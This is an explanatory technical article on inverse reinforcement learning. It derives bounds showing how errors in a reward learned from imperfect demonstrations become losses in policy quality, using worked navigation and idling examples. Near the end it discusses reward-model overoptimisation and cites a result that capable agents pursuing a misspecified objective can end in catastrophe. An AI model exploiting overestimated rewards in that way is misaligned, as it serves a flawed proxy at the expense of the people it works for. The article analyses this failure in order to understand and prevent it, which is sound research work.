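# How errors in a reward learned from imperfect demonstrations turn into losses in policy quality

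## What is learned from demonstrations, and how is the result judged?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a way to find out what a natural system optimises and to teach a machine a skill by example. To learn a skill this way, the machine must also choose its own behaviour by optimising the inferred reward, so mistakes in that reward can lead to mistakes in what it does.

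People use demonstrations because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say more generally that people are uncomfortable describing their intent and much more comfortable showing what they believe to be the right behaviour.

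### A small navigation task

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an agent that stands where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. A simpler example with two paths is enough to introduce the terms. Suppose a robot starts at a junction and has three time steps. A road leads to a garden, which the robot always reaches in one step. A cliff path leads to a cave, but the robot reaches it only one time in five; otherwise it slides back to the junction and can choose again. Once in the garden or the cave, it stays there. Each step is worth 1 in the garden, 2 in the cave and 0 at the junction.

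The junction, the garden and the cave are the states, written s. Taking the road, trying the cliff path and waiting are the actions, a. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. For example, the cliff path leads to the cave with probability 0.2 and to the junction with probability 0.8. The reward r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on the time step. The horizon H is the number of steps, and a policy's return is its expected total reward over those steps.

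Taking the road earns 0 at the junction and then 1 twice, a return of 2. Trying the cliff path first earns 2 twice if the robot gets through; if it slides back, the road still earns 1 on the last step. That averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so the road is the better choice even though the cave earns more per step. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a person may likewise prefer the treasure but recommend another path because the treasure is so hard to reach.

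Two functions keep track of such sums. The value function V gives the return still to come from a state if the agent follows a given policy. The Q-function gives the return still to come if the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where h is the time step and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the first step, with the best choices afterwards, the road has a Q-value of 2 and the cliff path one of 1.6.

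Many papers instead use tasks that never end. To keep the total reward finite, they multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. This sum is called the effective horizon and takes the place of H.

The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted where γ is in use. The road policy spends one step at the junction and two in the garden. The policy that tries the cliff path once and then falls back on the road spends on average 1.8 steps at the junction, 0.8 in the garden and 0.4 in the cave. Multiplying these times by the rewards gives the returns again: 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 for the cliff path. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), write the return in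 just this way, as the inner product of occupancy and reward. An error in the reward of some state therefore changes a policy's apparent return in proportion to the time the policy spends there. (In discounted problems some authors rescale occupancy by 1−γ so that it sums to 1, and the return then picks up a factor of 1/(1−γ).)

The learned policy is judged by its policy loss, J(π⋆) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the return of policy π under the true reward, π⋆ is the best policy and π̂ is the policy the learner chose. A robot that tries the cliff path first has a policy loss of 0.4. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, call the same difference the suboptimality gap. Because policy loss is measured against the best policy rather than the demonstrator, a perfect copy of a mediocre demonstrator still has a loss.

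### Why infer a reward at all?

A learner that sees only states and actions could train a policy to reproduce them, which is behavioural cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares cloning with inferring a reward, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection but has no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that infers a reward may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply this to new streets.

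The same thing happens at the junction if someone builds a bridge along the cliff, so that the path to the cave always works. The cave route now returns 4, and a robot that knows the true reward switches to it. A clone of the old behaviour still takes the road and returns 2. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, treat this as the whole reason for inferring a reward, since the learner may not know the environment in which it will have to act.

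A learned reward does not always transfer to new transition probabilities, though, because demonstrations in one environment reveal little about it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated tasks with 20 states and 5 actions that shared a reward but had different transition probabilities. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst policy loss over 1,000 unseen sets of transition probabilities, using a version of return that also gives credit for randomness in the policy. In one series, the best rewards learned across ten different sets had a worst loss of 0.029, against 0.151 for a cloned policy, but a reward learned under a single set did worse than the clone, at 0.182. In a second series, where the transitions varied more unevenly, the single-set reward again did worse, at 0.244 against 0.200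 for the clone.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

If the demonstrator always takes the road, the learner can infer very little about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant, makes every policy optimal, including taking the road. Doubling all the true rewards doesn't change which choice is best. Even if the learner knew that the junction has reward 0 and the garden has reward 1, the road would remain the best choice for every cave reward up to 3, which includes both the true value of 2 and a value of −100.

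The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. When the demonstrator is imperfect, Kim and colleagues widen it to include every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is within a stated amount of optimal. More data of the same kind do not narrow the set to a single reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data, so algorithms need a further rule for picking one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. A later family of methods picks the least committal reward that agrees with the demonstrations. These rules determine which reward the algorithm returns without adding evidence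 about what the demonstrator wants.

Demonstrations in a different environment add evidence about the reward, sometimes even when the demonstrator cannot reach a goal. In a maze experiment by Villin and colleagues, the algorithm chose the mazes for the demonstrations, and it often chose ones whose goals were all walled off. Their simulated demonstrator acts at random when its choices don't affect its reward, so its random movement in an open maze with no reachable goal showed that the reachable squares all had the same reward.

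### How demonstrations fall short

All of this assumed that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly and that the policy is optimal. Real data fail on both counts.

There may be too few demonstrations. The usual estimate of a demonstrator's policy is the share of visits to a state in which the demonstrator took each action. For states without data, Metelli and colleagues give every action the same probability, but only as a placeholder. Estimates based on few visits are also unreliable. A demonstrator who takes the cliff path one time in ten will still take the road on all of five trips 59 per cent of the time.

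Demonstrators also make random slips. The standard assumption is that they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator. An assumption like this about how actions depend on the reward is called a demonstrator model. This one allows for errors but makes them rarer the more reward they lose.

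Systematic bias does not average out like that. Hong and colleagues list short-sightedness and optimism among the biases that behavioural economists have found, and give the example of a person who steers a robotic arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar. Suppose a demonstrator at the junction knows the true rewards but wrongly believes that the cliff path works half the time. The demonstrator therefore values the path at 2.5 and tries it. A learner that knows the real odds and assumes the demonstrator is competent must conclude that the cave is worth at least 3. If it estimates more than 3, it will try the cliff path too and lose at least 0.4. More demonstrations from the same person would make the learner more confident in its wrong conclusion about the cave.

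In general, behaviour alone cannot determine which explanation is right. Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), note that either a term in the reward or a bias in the planning could account for any particular behaviour. For example, someone who avoids the cliff path may dislike caves or may misjudge the odds.

Large datasets usually mix demonstrators of different skill. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of driving data from electric vehicles, which has no record of each driver's skill. They warn that treating every driver as an expert can produce unsafe behaviour. Even a single skill rating per person may not be enough, because demonstrators are often good in some contexts and poor in others.

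Finally, some situations never appear in the data. A competent demonstrator seldom gets into trouble, so the demonstrations seldom show how to recover. Gammelli and colleagues describe how small errors carry a cloned policy into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes further errors. There is also little or no data for learning the reward in those states. In the junction example, the demonstrations contain no visit to the cave.

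### From demonstrations to policy loss

Errors can enter or grow at several steps. The learner estimates the demonstrator's policy from the recorded actions, and often has to estimate the transition probabilities too. From these it infers a reward, using a model of the demonstrator and a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. It then optimises that reward, and the true reward determines how good the resulting policy is.

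Mistakes about the environment matter as much as mistakes about the demonstrator. If the learner believes that the cliff path works half the time and watches a well-informed demonstrator take the road, it will conclude that the cave is worth at most 1.5 and rule out the true reward. Lindner and colleagues observe, however, that a wrong reward in a hard-to-reach state will do little harm to the policy, since the agent spends hardly any time there.

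A learned reward can therefore score well on one measure and badly on another. Fit to the demonstrations is how well the reward, combined with a demonstrator model, predicts the recorded actions. Reward error is the difference between the learned and the true reward for a state and action. The uniform reward error, ε, is the largest such difference over all states and actions, and the average reward error is the mean over those that a given policy, usually the demonstrator's, visits. Policy loss concerns only the return of the policy obtained from the learned reward. The table compares four learned rewards, all of which correctly assign the junction a reward of 0.

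| Learned reward: garden, cave | Is the road optimal, as demonstrated? | Uniform reward error ε | Policy loss, original task | Policy loss with the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0 | yes, along with everything else | 2 | 0 to 0.88, depending on how ties break | 0 to 2 |
| 1, 3.2 | no | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Three of these rewards have the same uniform error but quite different losses. The reward with the smallest uniform error is the only one certain to cause a loss in the original task. Both rewards that give the garden a value of 1 have an average error of zero over the demonstrator's visits, because the demonstrator never enters the cave.

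A wrong reward can even fit the demonstrations better than the true one. Hong and colleagues study the common method of maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the road at the first step with probability 0.60 under the true reward, and with probability 0.98 if every reward is multiplied by ten. If all the demonstrations take the road, the scaled reward fits better. It has a uniform reward error of 18 but a policy loss of zero.

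The most important measure depends on where the reward will be used. For computing an optimal policy in a known and unchanging environment, Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), give the lenient standard that it is enough to learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Hong and colleagues instead measure the distance between rewards, because some environments have transitions that amplify small disagreements between two rewards, and they cannot bound performance without knowing the environment. However, the raw distance is too strict. Over a fixed number of steps, adding 5 to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount and changes no decision, yet it counts as an error of 5 everywhere. Villin and colleagues remove the best-fitting constant before they compute reward error, and they report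 policy loss separately.

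## How much can be lost if every reward estimate is nearly right?

Uniform reward error limits how large the policy loss can be, even though it was a poor guide to the actual loss at the junction. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the policy loss is at most 2Hε over H steps, and at most 2ε/(1−γ) with discounting. The short proof also shows why the actual loss is often far smaller.

### Deriving the bound

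Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. J(π) is again the true return of a policy, and Ĵ(π) is its return under r̂. The best policy π⋆ maximises J, while the chosen policy π̂ maximises Ĵ. Adding and subtracting the learned returns of both policies splits the policy loss into three differences:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward undervalues the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂, so dropping it can't make the right-hand side smaller.

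Each remaining bracket compares one policy with itself under two rewards. The policy visits the same states either way, so the difference in return is its occupancy multiplied by the difference in reward. With d⋆ for the occupancy of π⋆ and d̂ for that of π̂, the two brackets add up to

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ [d⋆(s, a) − d̂(s, a)] × [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)],

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Lindner and colleagues prove this inequality for a finite horizon, in a version that starts from any state and action and lets the reward change from step to step.

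A reward error affects the bound only where the best policy and the chosen policy spend different amounts of time. It raises the bound if the learned reward is too low where the best policy spends more time, or too high where the chosen policy does. An error that is the same everywhere cancels because both policies spend the same total time.

To get a bound in terms of ε alone, assume the worst about everything else. The two policies never take the same action in the same state, and every estimate is off by ε in the harmful direction. Each occupancy sums to 1/(1−γ), or to H over a fixed number of steps, so each policy contributes ε/(1−γ) or Hε. Hence

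J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ), or 2Hε over H steps.

The junction shows how loose these assumptions can make the bound. When the learned reward is 1 for the garden and 3.2 for the cave, the chosen policy spends an average of 0.4 steps in the cave, while the best policy spends none. The cave's true reward is 2, so the occupancy inequality limits the loss to (0 − 0.4) × (2 − 3.2) = 0.48. The actual loss is 0.4. The difference of 0.08 is the middle bracket, which is the gap between the learned returns of the cliff path (2.08) and the road (2). The uniform bound is 2 × 3 × 1.2 = 7.2, although the best policy earns only 2 in total.

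The bound so far assumes that the learner optimises r̂ perfectly. If its policy falls short of the best learned return by up to η, the middle bracket can be as large as η and the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ) + η. The extra term is larger if the policy can fall short at every decision. *Upper bounds on policy loss* shows that it is η/(1−γ) when each action may look up to η worse than the best available one. With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.001 at each decision can reduce the return by 0.1 in total.

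The bound applies whatever the source of the reward error. In *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026), the error is noise that the algorithm adds to protect private data. If the noise never exceeds ζ, it adds 2KHζ to the bound over K episodes of H steps, or the familiar 2Hζ per episode.

### A task that reaches the bound

No smaller multiple of ε bounds the loss for every task. Consider a single state with two actions, whose true rewards are 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. The learner estimates both at 0.5, so its uniform error is ε. Because the estimates tie, the learner may take the worse action at every step. It then loses 2ε per step, for a total of 2ε/(1−γ) with discounting, or 2Hε over H undiscounted steps.

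The example doesn't depend on a tie. Let the true rewards be 0.5 + 0.99ε and 0.5 − 0.99ε, and let the learner estimate the better action at 0.5 − 0.01ε and the worse one at 0.5 + 0.01ε. Both errors have size ε, but the learner rates the worse action higher, so it chooses that action and loses 1.98ε per step.

The loss in this task is tolerable. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the learner loses 2 out of a possible return of 51, or about 4 per cent. A longer horizon increases the loss and the best return by the same factor, so the percentage stays the same. Losing 2ε per step is serious only when the best policy earns little per step.

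### Going to the goal or idling

Tasks with a single reward at the end are like that. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses once, at the start, between heading for a goal and idling forever. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 at time 10, which is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 at the start. Every other true reward is 0, including the reward for idling. The learner estimates every reward correctly except the one for idling, which it estimates as slightly positive.

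If the estimated reward for idling is 0.009 per step, idling forever appears to be worth 0.009 × 100 = 0.90. That is just below the 0.904 from going to the goal, so the agent goes to the goal and loses nothing. If the estimate is 0.010, idling forever appears to be worth 1.00, so the agent idles forever and loses the entire 0.904. The switch happens at an estimate of 0.00904, and changes that don't cross that value don't affect the loss.

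An error of 0.010 in the idling reward is enough to keep the agent from a goal reward of 1, because the agent collects the goal reward once but expects to collect the idling reward at every step. Spread over the effective horizon of 100 steps, the goal is worth only 0.009 per step, less than the error. With γ = 0.999, the goal's value at the start rises to 0.990, but the agent also expects to idle for longer, so an idling reward estimate of 0.001 is enough to keep it from the goal. With γ = 0.9, the estimate would have to be 0.035.

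The occupancy inequality gives 100 × 0.010 = 1.00 for this case, close to the true loss of 0.904. The uniform bound gives 2, because it also covers the possibility that the learner undervalues the route to the goal.

The bound also gives the smallest error that could cause a given loss. A loss of 0.904 requires an error of at least 0.0045 in at least one reward estimate, so a learner that could guarantee smaller errors everywhere would have ruled out idling.

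However, a policy with a small loss can still fail at its task. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, point out that discounting can make reaching a goal and never reaching it almost equally good. For example, with γ = 0.9, a goal that gives a reward of 1 at time 50 is worth only 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches it has a loss of 0.005. The designer of such a task has to choose the rewards and the discount factor so that failure produces a noticeable loss.

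### When errors leave the policy unchanged

The action gap of a state is the difference in Q-value, under the true reward, between its best and second-best actions. This gap explains why the agent could tolerate some error without any loss.

Changing every reward by at most ε changes the discounted return of any policy by at most ε/(1−γ). An action's optimal Q-value, which is the best return achievable after taking it, therefore also changes by at most ε/(1−γ). In the worst case, the best action's Q-value falls by this amount and the second-best action's rises by it. If the best action leads by more than 2ε/(1−γ) in every state, the optimal policy doesn't change. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) contains a proof of the second half of this argument, that the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, is optimal whenever every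 Q-error is below half the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state.

In the goal task, setting out has a Q-value of 0.904 and idling has a Q-value of 0, a gap of 0.904. The condition therefore guarantees the right choice when ε is below 0.00452. The agent still chose correctly with errors up to twice that size, because only the idling reward was wrong. If the learner also underestimated every reward on the way to the goal and after it by ε, the choice would flip at exactly 0.00452.

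The gap can be much smaller in a task that looks almost the same. Suppose the agent can stop idling and set out whenever it likes. Idling for one step then only delays the goal, which lowers the value from 0.904 to 0.895. The gap shrinks to 0.009, and the condition guarantees the right policy only for ε below 0.000045. The agent's behaviour still switches at an idling estimate of 0.00904, so the condition, though sufficient for an unchanged policy, is far stricter than necessary here.

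This version also shows how a total loss can occur even when the gap is tiny. At an estimate of 0.010, the agent prefers to wait one step and then leave. One step later it faces the same choice and waits again. Each delay loses at most 0.009, but the agent never leaves, so the losses add up to the full 0.904.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the usual trade-off, in which a larger gap makes a mistake less likely but more harmful. This applies to a single decision. The whole policy's loss depends on how often the agent faces such decisions and whether it gets them wrong every time.

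The bound on the loss improves when small gaps are rare. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand set out to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their Q-values are still far off. If the share of states with a gap below some small t shrinks in proportion to t^ζ, where a larger ζ ≥ 0 means small gaps are rarer, then the average loss is at most proportional to the largest Q-error raised to the power 1 + ζ. For ζ = 1, halving the largest Q-error cuts this bound to a quarter. For ζ = 0, the bound is linear again.

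Continuous actions, such as steering angles, have no second-best option and so no gap in this sense. The loss depends instead on how steeply the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) includes a result based on this steepness. In its simplest case, the chosen action is optimal wherever the value falls steeply enough compared with the estimation error, and elsewhere a single decision loses at most twice the Q-error in value.

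### Errors in values instead of rewards

Singh and Yee's own bound concerns a different kind of error, in the value function. Their agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities but has only an approximate value function V̂, off by up to δ in any state. It looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′). Singh and Yee showed that the loss is at most 2γδ/(1−γ), which rules out the arbitrarily bad behaviour that researchers at the time worried small errors in V̂ might cause. Their bound improves on a result from a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of γ.

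Their proof starts from the state where the agent loses most. Let L be the loss there. The agent takes an action b that looks at least as good as the optimal action a. At worst, V̂ is δ too low in the states that follow a and δ too high in those that follow b. Discounting shrinks both errors by γ, so b is truly worse than a by at most 2γδ, if the agent were to act optimally from then on. It will not, but wherever it lands, it loses at most L from there, one step later. So

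L ≤ 2γδ + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ).

The argument relies on few assumptions about how the agent evaluates the future. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) extends the bound to agents that take risk into account. The proof still works because their measure of future value never falls when every outcome improves, and if every outcome rises by a fixed amount, the measure rises by the same amount.

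For an agent that chooses actions by approximate Q-values, Singh and Yee's bound on the loss is 2δ/(1−γ), where δ is the largest Q-error. The numerator has no γ because Q-errors affect the comparison between actions directly, not through the discounted value of the next state. If both the value function and the rewards are approximate, the bound is (2γδ + 2ε)/(1−γ), where δ is the largest error in the value function and ε is the largest error in the rewards.

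These formulas resemble the reward bound, but their errors are on a different scale. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 1/(1−γ). An error of 0.5 is therefore half the full range of a reward, but it may be trivial for a value of 80.

Value errors are also easier to detect than reward errors. Singh and Yee's δ depends on the unknown optimal values, but the agent can bound it by recomputing V̂ with a one-step lookahead. If no value changes by more than Δ, then δ is at most Δ/(1−γ). However, the lookahead uses the learned reward, so Δ can be zero even when that reward is wrong.

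### Counting the horizon only once

For γ = 0.99, the direct argument bounds the loss at 200ε. Deriving a reward bound from the value bound gives a result 100 times looser. Reward errors of ε lead to Q-errors of up to ε/(1−γ), and putting these into Singh and Yee's formula gives a loss of at most 2ε/(1−γ)², which is 20,000ε for the same γ.

Metelli and colleagues cover both routes from reward error to policy loss in one theorem for H steps. If the reward error is at most ε, the Q-value error is at most Hε. If the Q-value error is at most δ, the policy loss is at most 2Hδ. Combining these two steps bounds the policy loss by 2H²ε, but the theorem also includes a direct step from reward error to policy loss, which gives a bound of only 2Hε. They prove the direct step by adding and subtracting learned returns, as above. The theorem compares whole feasible reward sets, matching each reward in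 the true set with a close one in the estimated set and vice versa, but the bounds apply to each matched pair.

The longer route is correct but gives a loose bound, because it combines two worst cases that can't happen together. In the one-state task with γ = 0.99, both actions have a learned Q-value of 50. The better action has a true Q-value of 50 + 100ε. The worse one, taken once and followed by the better one, has 50 + 98ε. The Q-errors of 100ε and 98ε are large, but they have the same sign and almost cancel when the agent compares the actions. Choosing the worse action loses 2ε per step. The Q-value bound assumes that errors of 100ε can occur in opposite directions, which would allow a loss of 200ε at every step.

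The waste is also visible in the proof for H steps. A Q-value includes all later rewards, so an error in the last step's reward is part of the Q-error at every step. The longer route adds up these Q-errors and so counts that one reward error H times. Using the exact limit on the Q-error at each step, which falls from Hε at the first step to ε at the last, only reduces the total from 2H²ε to H(H+1)ε.

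The same pair of results appears in work on control with an approximate model. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) derives one bound from the approximate model's value function and another from the true model's. When the models differ only in their rewards, with uniform error ε, the first bound reduces to 2ε/(1−γ) and the second to 2ε/(1−γ)². Both bound the same loss, so the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the method of proof.

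With γ = 0.99, the direct bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 if reward errors are below 0.0005. The longer route would require errors below 0.000005, which is 100 times smaller.

Unlike reward errors, errors in the transition probabilities can multiply the loss by a second factor of the effective horizon. Suppose a machine can run in a fast mode that gives a reward of 1 per step or a safe mode that gives 0.9999, with γ = 0.99. Unknown to the learner, each step in fast mode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the machine permanently. The learner picks fast mode and gets a return of 99.02 instead of 99.99, a loss of 0.97. A reward error of 0.0001 could reduce the return by at most 0.02. Missing the risk of a breakdown causes a much larger loss because a breakdown eliminates all later rewards. In the bound by Bozkurt and colleagues, the transition error is therefore multiplied by the range of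 the value function, which can be as large as the effective horizon.

### How strict is uniform error?

Multiplying every reward at the junction by ten caused no loss, but it produced a uniform error of 18, so the bound is 2 × 3 × 18 = 108. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this overestimate by first rescaling the true reward to x·r + y, with any positive x and any y, which doesn't change which policy is best. If the learned reward is within ε of the rescaled one, the loss is at most 2ε/(x(1−γ)). With x = 10 and y = 0, the two rewards at the junction match exactly, so the bound is zero.

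Rescaling doesn't help if the estimate is badly wrong in a single state that no sensible policy visits. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' examples, a warehouse has room for 500 items, and the approximate model puts the cost of storing each item at 3.8 instead of 4. The uniform error is 100 per step, which is the error when the warehouse is full. But the policy computed from the approximate model soon reduces the stock to 2 items or fewer and keeps it there, where the error is at most 0.4.

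Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, call the largest error a rather unforgiving measure because the least-visited state determines it, so it shrinks slowly when the data are spread unevenly over many states. Most learning algorithms instead reduce some weighted average of the errors. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also observe that even the earliest bound of this type, which they credit to Ward Whitt in 1978, requires accuracy in only a few places.

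In the occupancy inequality, reward errors matter at the states and actions that π⋆ or π̂ visits. Demonstrations from a good demonstrator cover much of what π⋆ visits, but π̂ is derived from the learned reward and may visit states and actions where there are no data. A small average reward error over the demonstrator's visits therefore can't replace ε in the bound.

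## Why can a reward that fits the demonstrations fail when optimised?

Fitting a reward to demonstrations keeps the prediction error small on average over the recorded states and actions. Even if the reward error is also small on average there, the optimised policy may often reach states and actions with little data, where the error can be large. Optimisation also favours states and actions whose learned reward is too high.

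### From average error to policy loss

Let μ(s, a) be the share of all steps in the data that fall on a state-action pair, and q(s, a) the same share for some policy π, which is its occupancy divided by H. The coverage coefficient of π is the largest ratio of the two:

C(π) = max q(s, a)/μ(s, a).

Ren and Xie (2026) use this definition in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, but compare the shares separately at each time step. A coefficient of 10 means that the policy visits some pair ten times as often as that pair appears in the data. If the policy visits a pair that isn't in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

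Now write e(s, a) for the size of the reward error. Multiplying and dividing by μ turns an average over the policy's visits into a weighted average over the data, a step known as a change of measure:

Σ q e = Σ μ (q/μ) e ≤ C(π) × Σ μ e.

The policy's average error is therefore at most C(π) times the average error in the data. Many algorithms minimise squared errors instead, and for these the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

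Σ q e ≤ √(C₂(π) × Σ μ e²), with C₂(π) = Σ q²/μ.

C₂(π) is the ratio q/μ averaged over the policy's own visits, so it can't exceed C(π). Together, the first inequality and the occupancy inequality bound the policy loss by H × [C(π⋆) + C(π̂)] × the average reward error in the data.

Suppose a demonstrator spends 999 of every 1,000 steps in an ordinary region, where the true reward is 0.4 and the learner estimates it correctly. The remaining step is in a rare region, where the true reward is 0 but the learner estimates 1. The average reward error over the demonstrator's visits is therefore 0.001. No policy can spend two consecutive steps in the rare region, so an agent can spend at most half its time there. The learner chooses a policy that alternates between the regions because its estimated reward is 0.7 per step, compared with 0.4 for staying in the ordinary region. The policy's true reward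 is only 0.2 per step. Its average reward error is 0.5, which is 500 times the average error over the demonstrator's visits.

Both inequalities are nearly exact here. The coverage coefficient is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, which is the actual value. The mean squared error in the data is also 0.001, because each error is either 0 or 1. C₂ is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999, or about 250.25, and the square root of 250.25 × 0.001 is 0.5 to three decimal places. Over 100 steps, the learner overestimates the return of its chosen policy by 50.

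An average error of 0.001 would have been harmless if every estimate had been off by 0.001. The average absolute error is the same whether the error is spread evenly or concentrated in a few estimates, but the mean squared error here is a thousand times smaller when the error is spread evenly. Neither measure detects errors in states that are missing from the data, such as the cave at the junction.

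### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

If the learner had underestimated the rare region's reward by the same amount instead of overestimating it, giving an estimate of −1, the chosen policy would have avoided the region and lost nothing.

Purely random errors have a similar effect when there are many policies to choose from. Suppose the learner knows that a familiar policy has a return of exactly 1. It also considers unfamiliar policies that all truly return 0, but its estimates of their returns have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that at least one unfamiliar policy looks better than the familiar one is 2.3 per cent with one unfamiliar policy, 50 per cent with 30 and 90 per cent with 100. If the learner chooses the policy with the highest estimated return, going from one unfamiliar policy to 100 lowers the expected true return of its choice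 from 0.98 to 0.10, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

The size of the largest error has a simple bound. Let X₁, …, X_K be the errors in the estimated returns of K policies, each normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any t > 0,

exp(t × E[max Xᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t × max Xᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(tXᵢ)] = K exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Xᵢ] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, so the expected largest error is at most σ√(2 ln K). For a million policies this bound is 5.3σ, and the exact value for independent errors is about 4.9σ. The bound grows slowly with the number of policies. A task with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, and its bound is 8.0σ. *Revisiting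 scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument to bound how much a language model can gain from optimisation.

The errors of real policies aren't independent, because two policies that pass through the same state share the error in its reward. The bound still holds, since its proof doesn't assume independence, but it may be far too high. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.99, most of the error is common to all the policies and doesn't affect the choice, and the expected largest error among a million policies falls to about 0.5σ. Shared errors can also make a bad policy easier to find. In the example of the two regions, a single wrong estimate raises the apparent return of every policy that often visits the rare region, so a search over a handful of policies is enough to find one of them. Such an error also violates the assumption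 that errors have mean zero, and any systematic overestimate adds to the bound of σ√(2 ln K).

A wider search doesn't always make the result worse when the learned reward contains errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers true rewards and errors that are independent and normal, with the same spread of errors for every candidate. On average, the true reward then rises with the learned one, but only by a fraction Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(error)) of the learned reward's increase. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. A wider search made the result worse in the example of the familiar policy because only the unfamiliar policies had uncertain returns, which is normal when a learner's data come from one demonstrator.

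*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a capable enough agent that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective provably ends in catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces a valuable outcome.

### Removing the overestimates

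In the proof of the 2Hε bound, the policy loss came from undervaluing the best policy and overvaluing the chosen one. Coverage affects these two errors differently. C(π⋆) is fixed before learning and is moderate if the demonstrator is good. C(π̂) depends on the errors in the learned reward, because they affect which policy is chosen, so a guarantee given in advance has to allow for the worst-covered policy that the optimiser could return.

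The difference can be large. Suppose a single decision has 1,001 options, and the best option makes up 90 per cent of the data and each of the others 0.01 per cent. The coverage coefficient is 1.1 for the policy that takes the best option and 10,000 for a policy that takes any other. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats dependence on the best policy's coverage alone as the theoretical sign that a method resists this failure.

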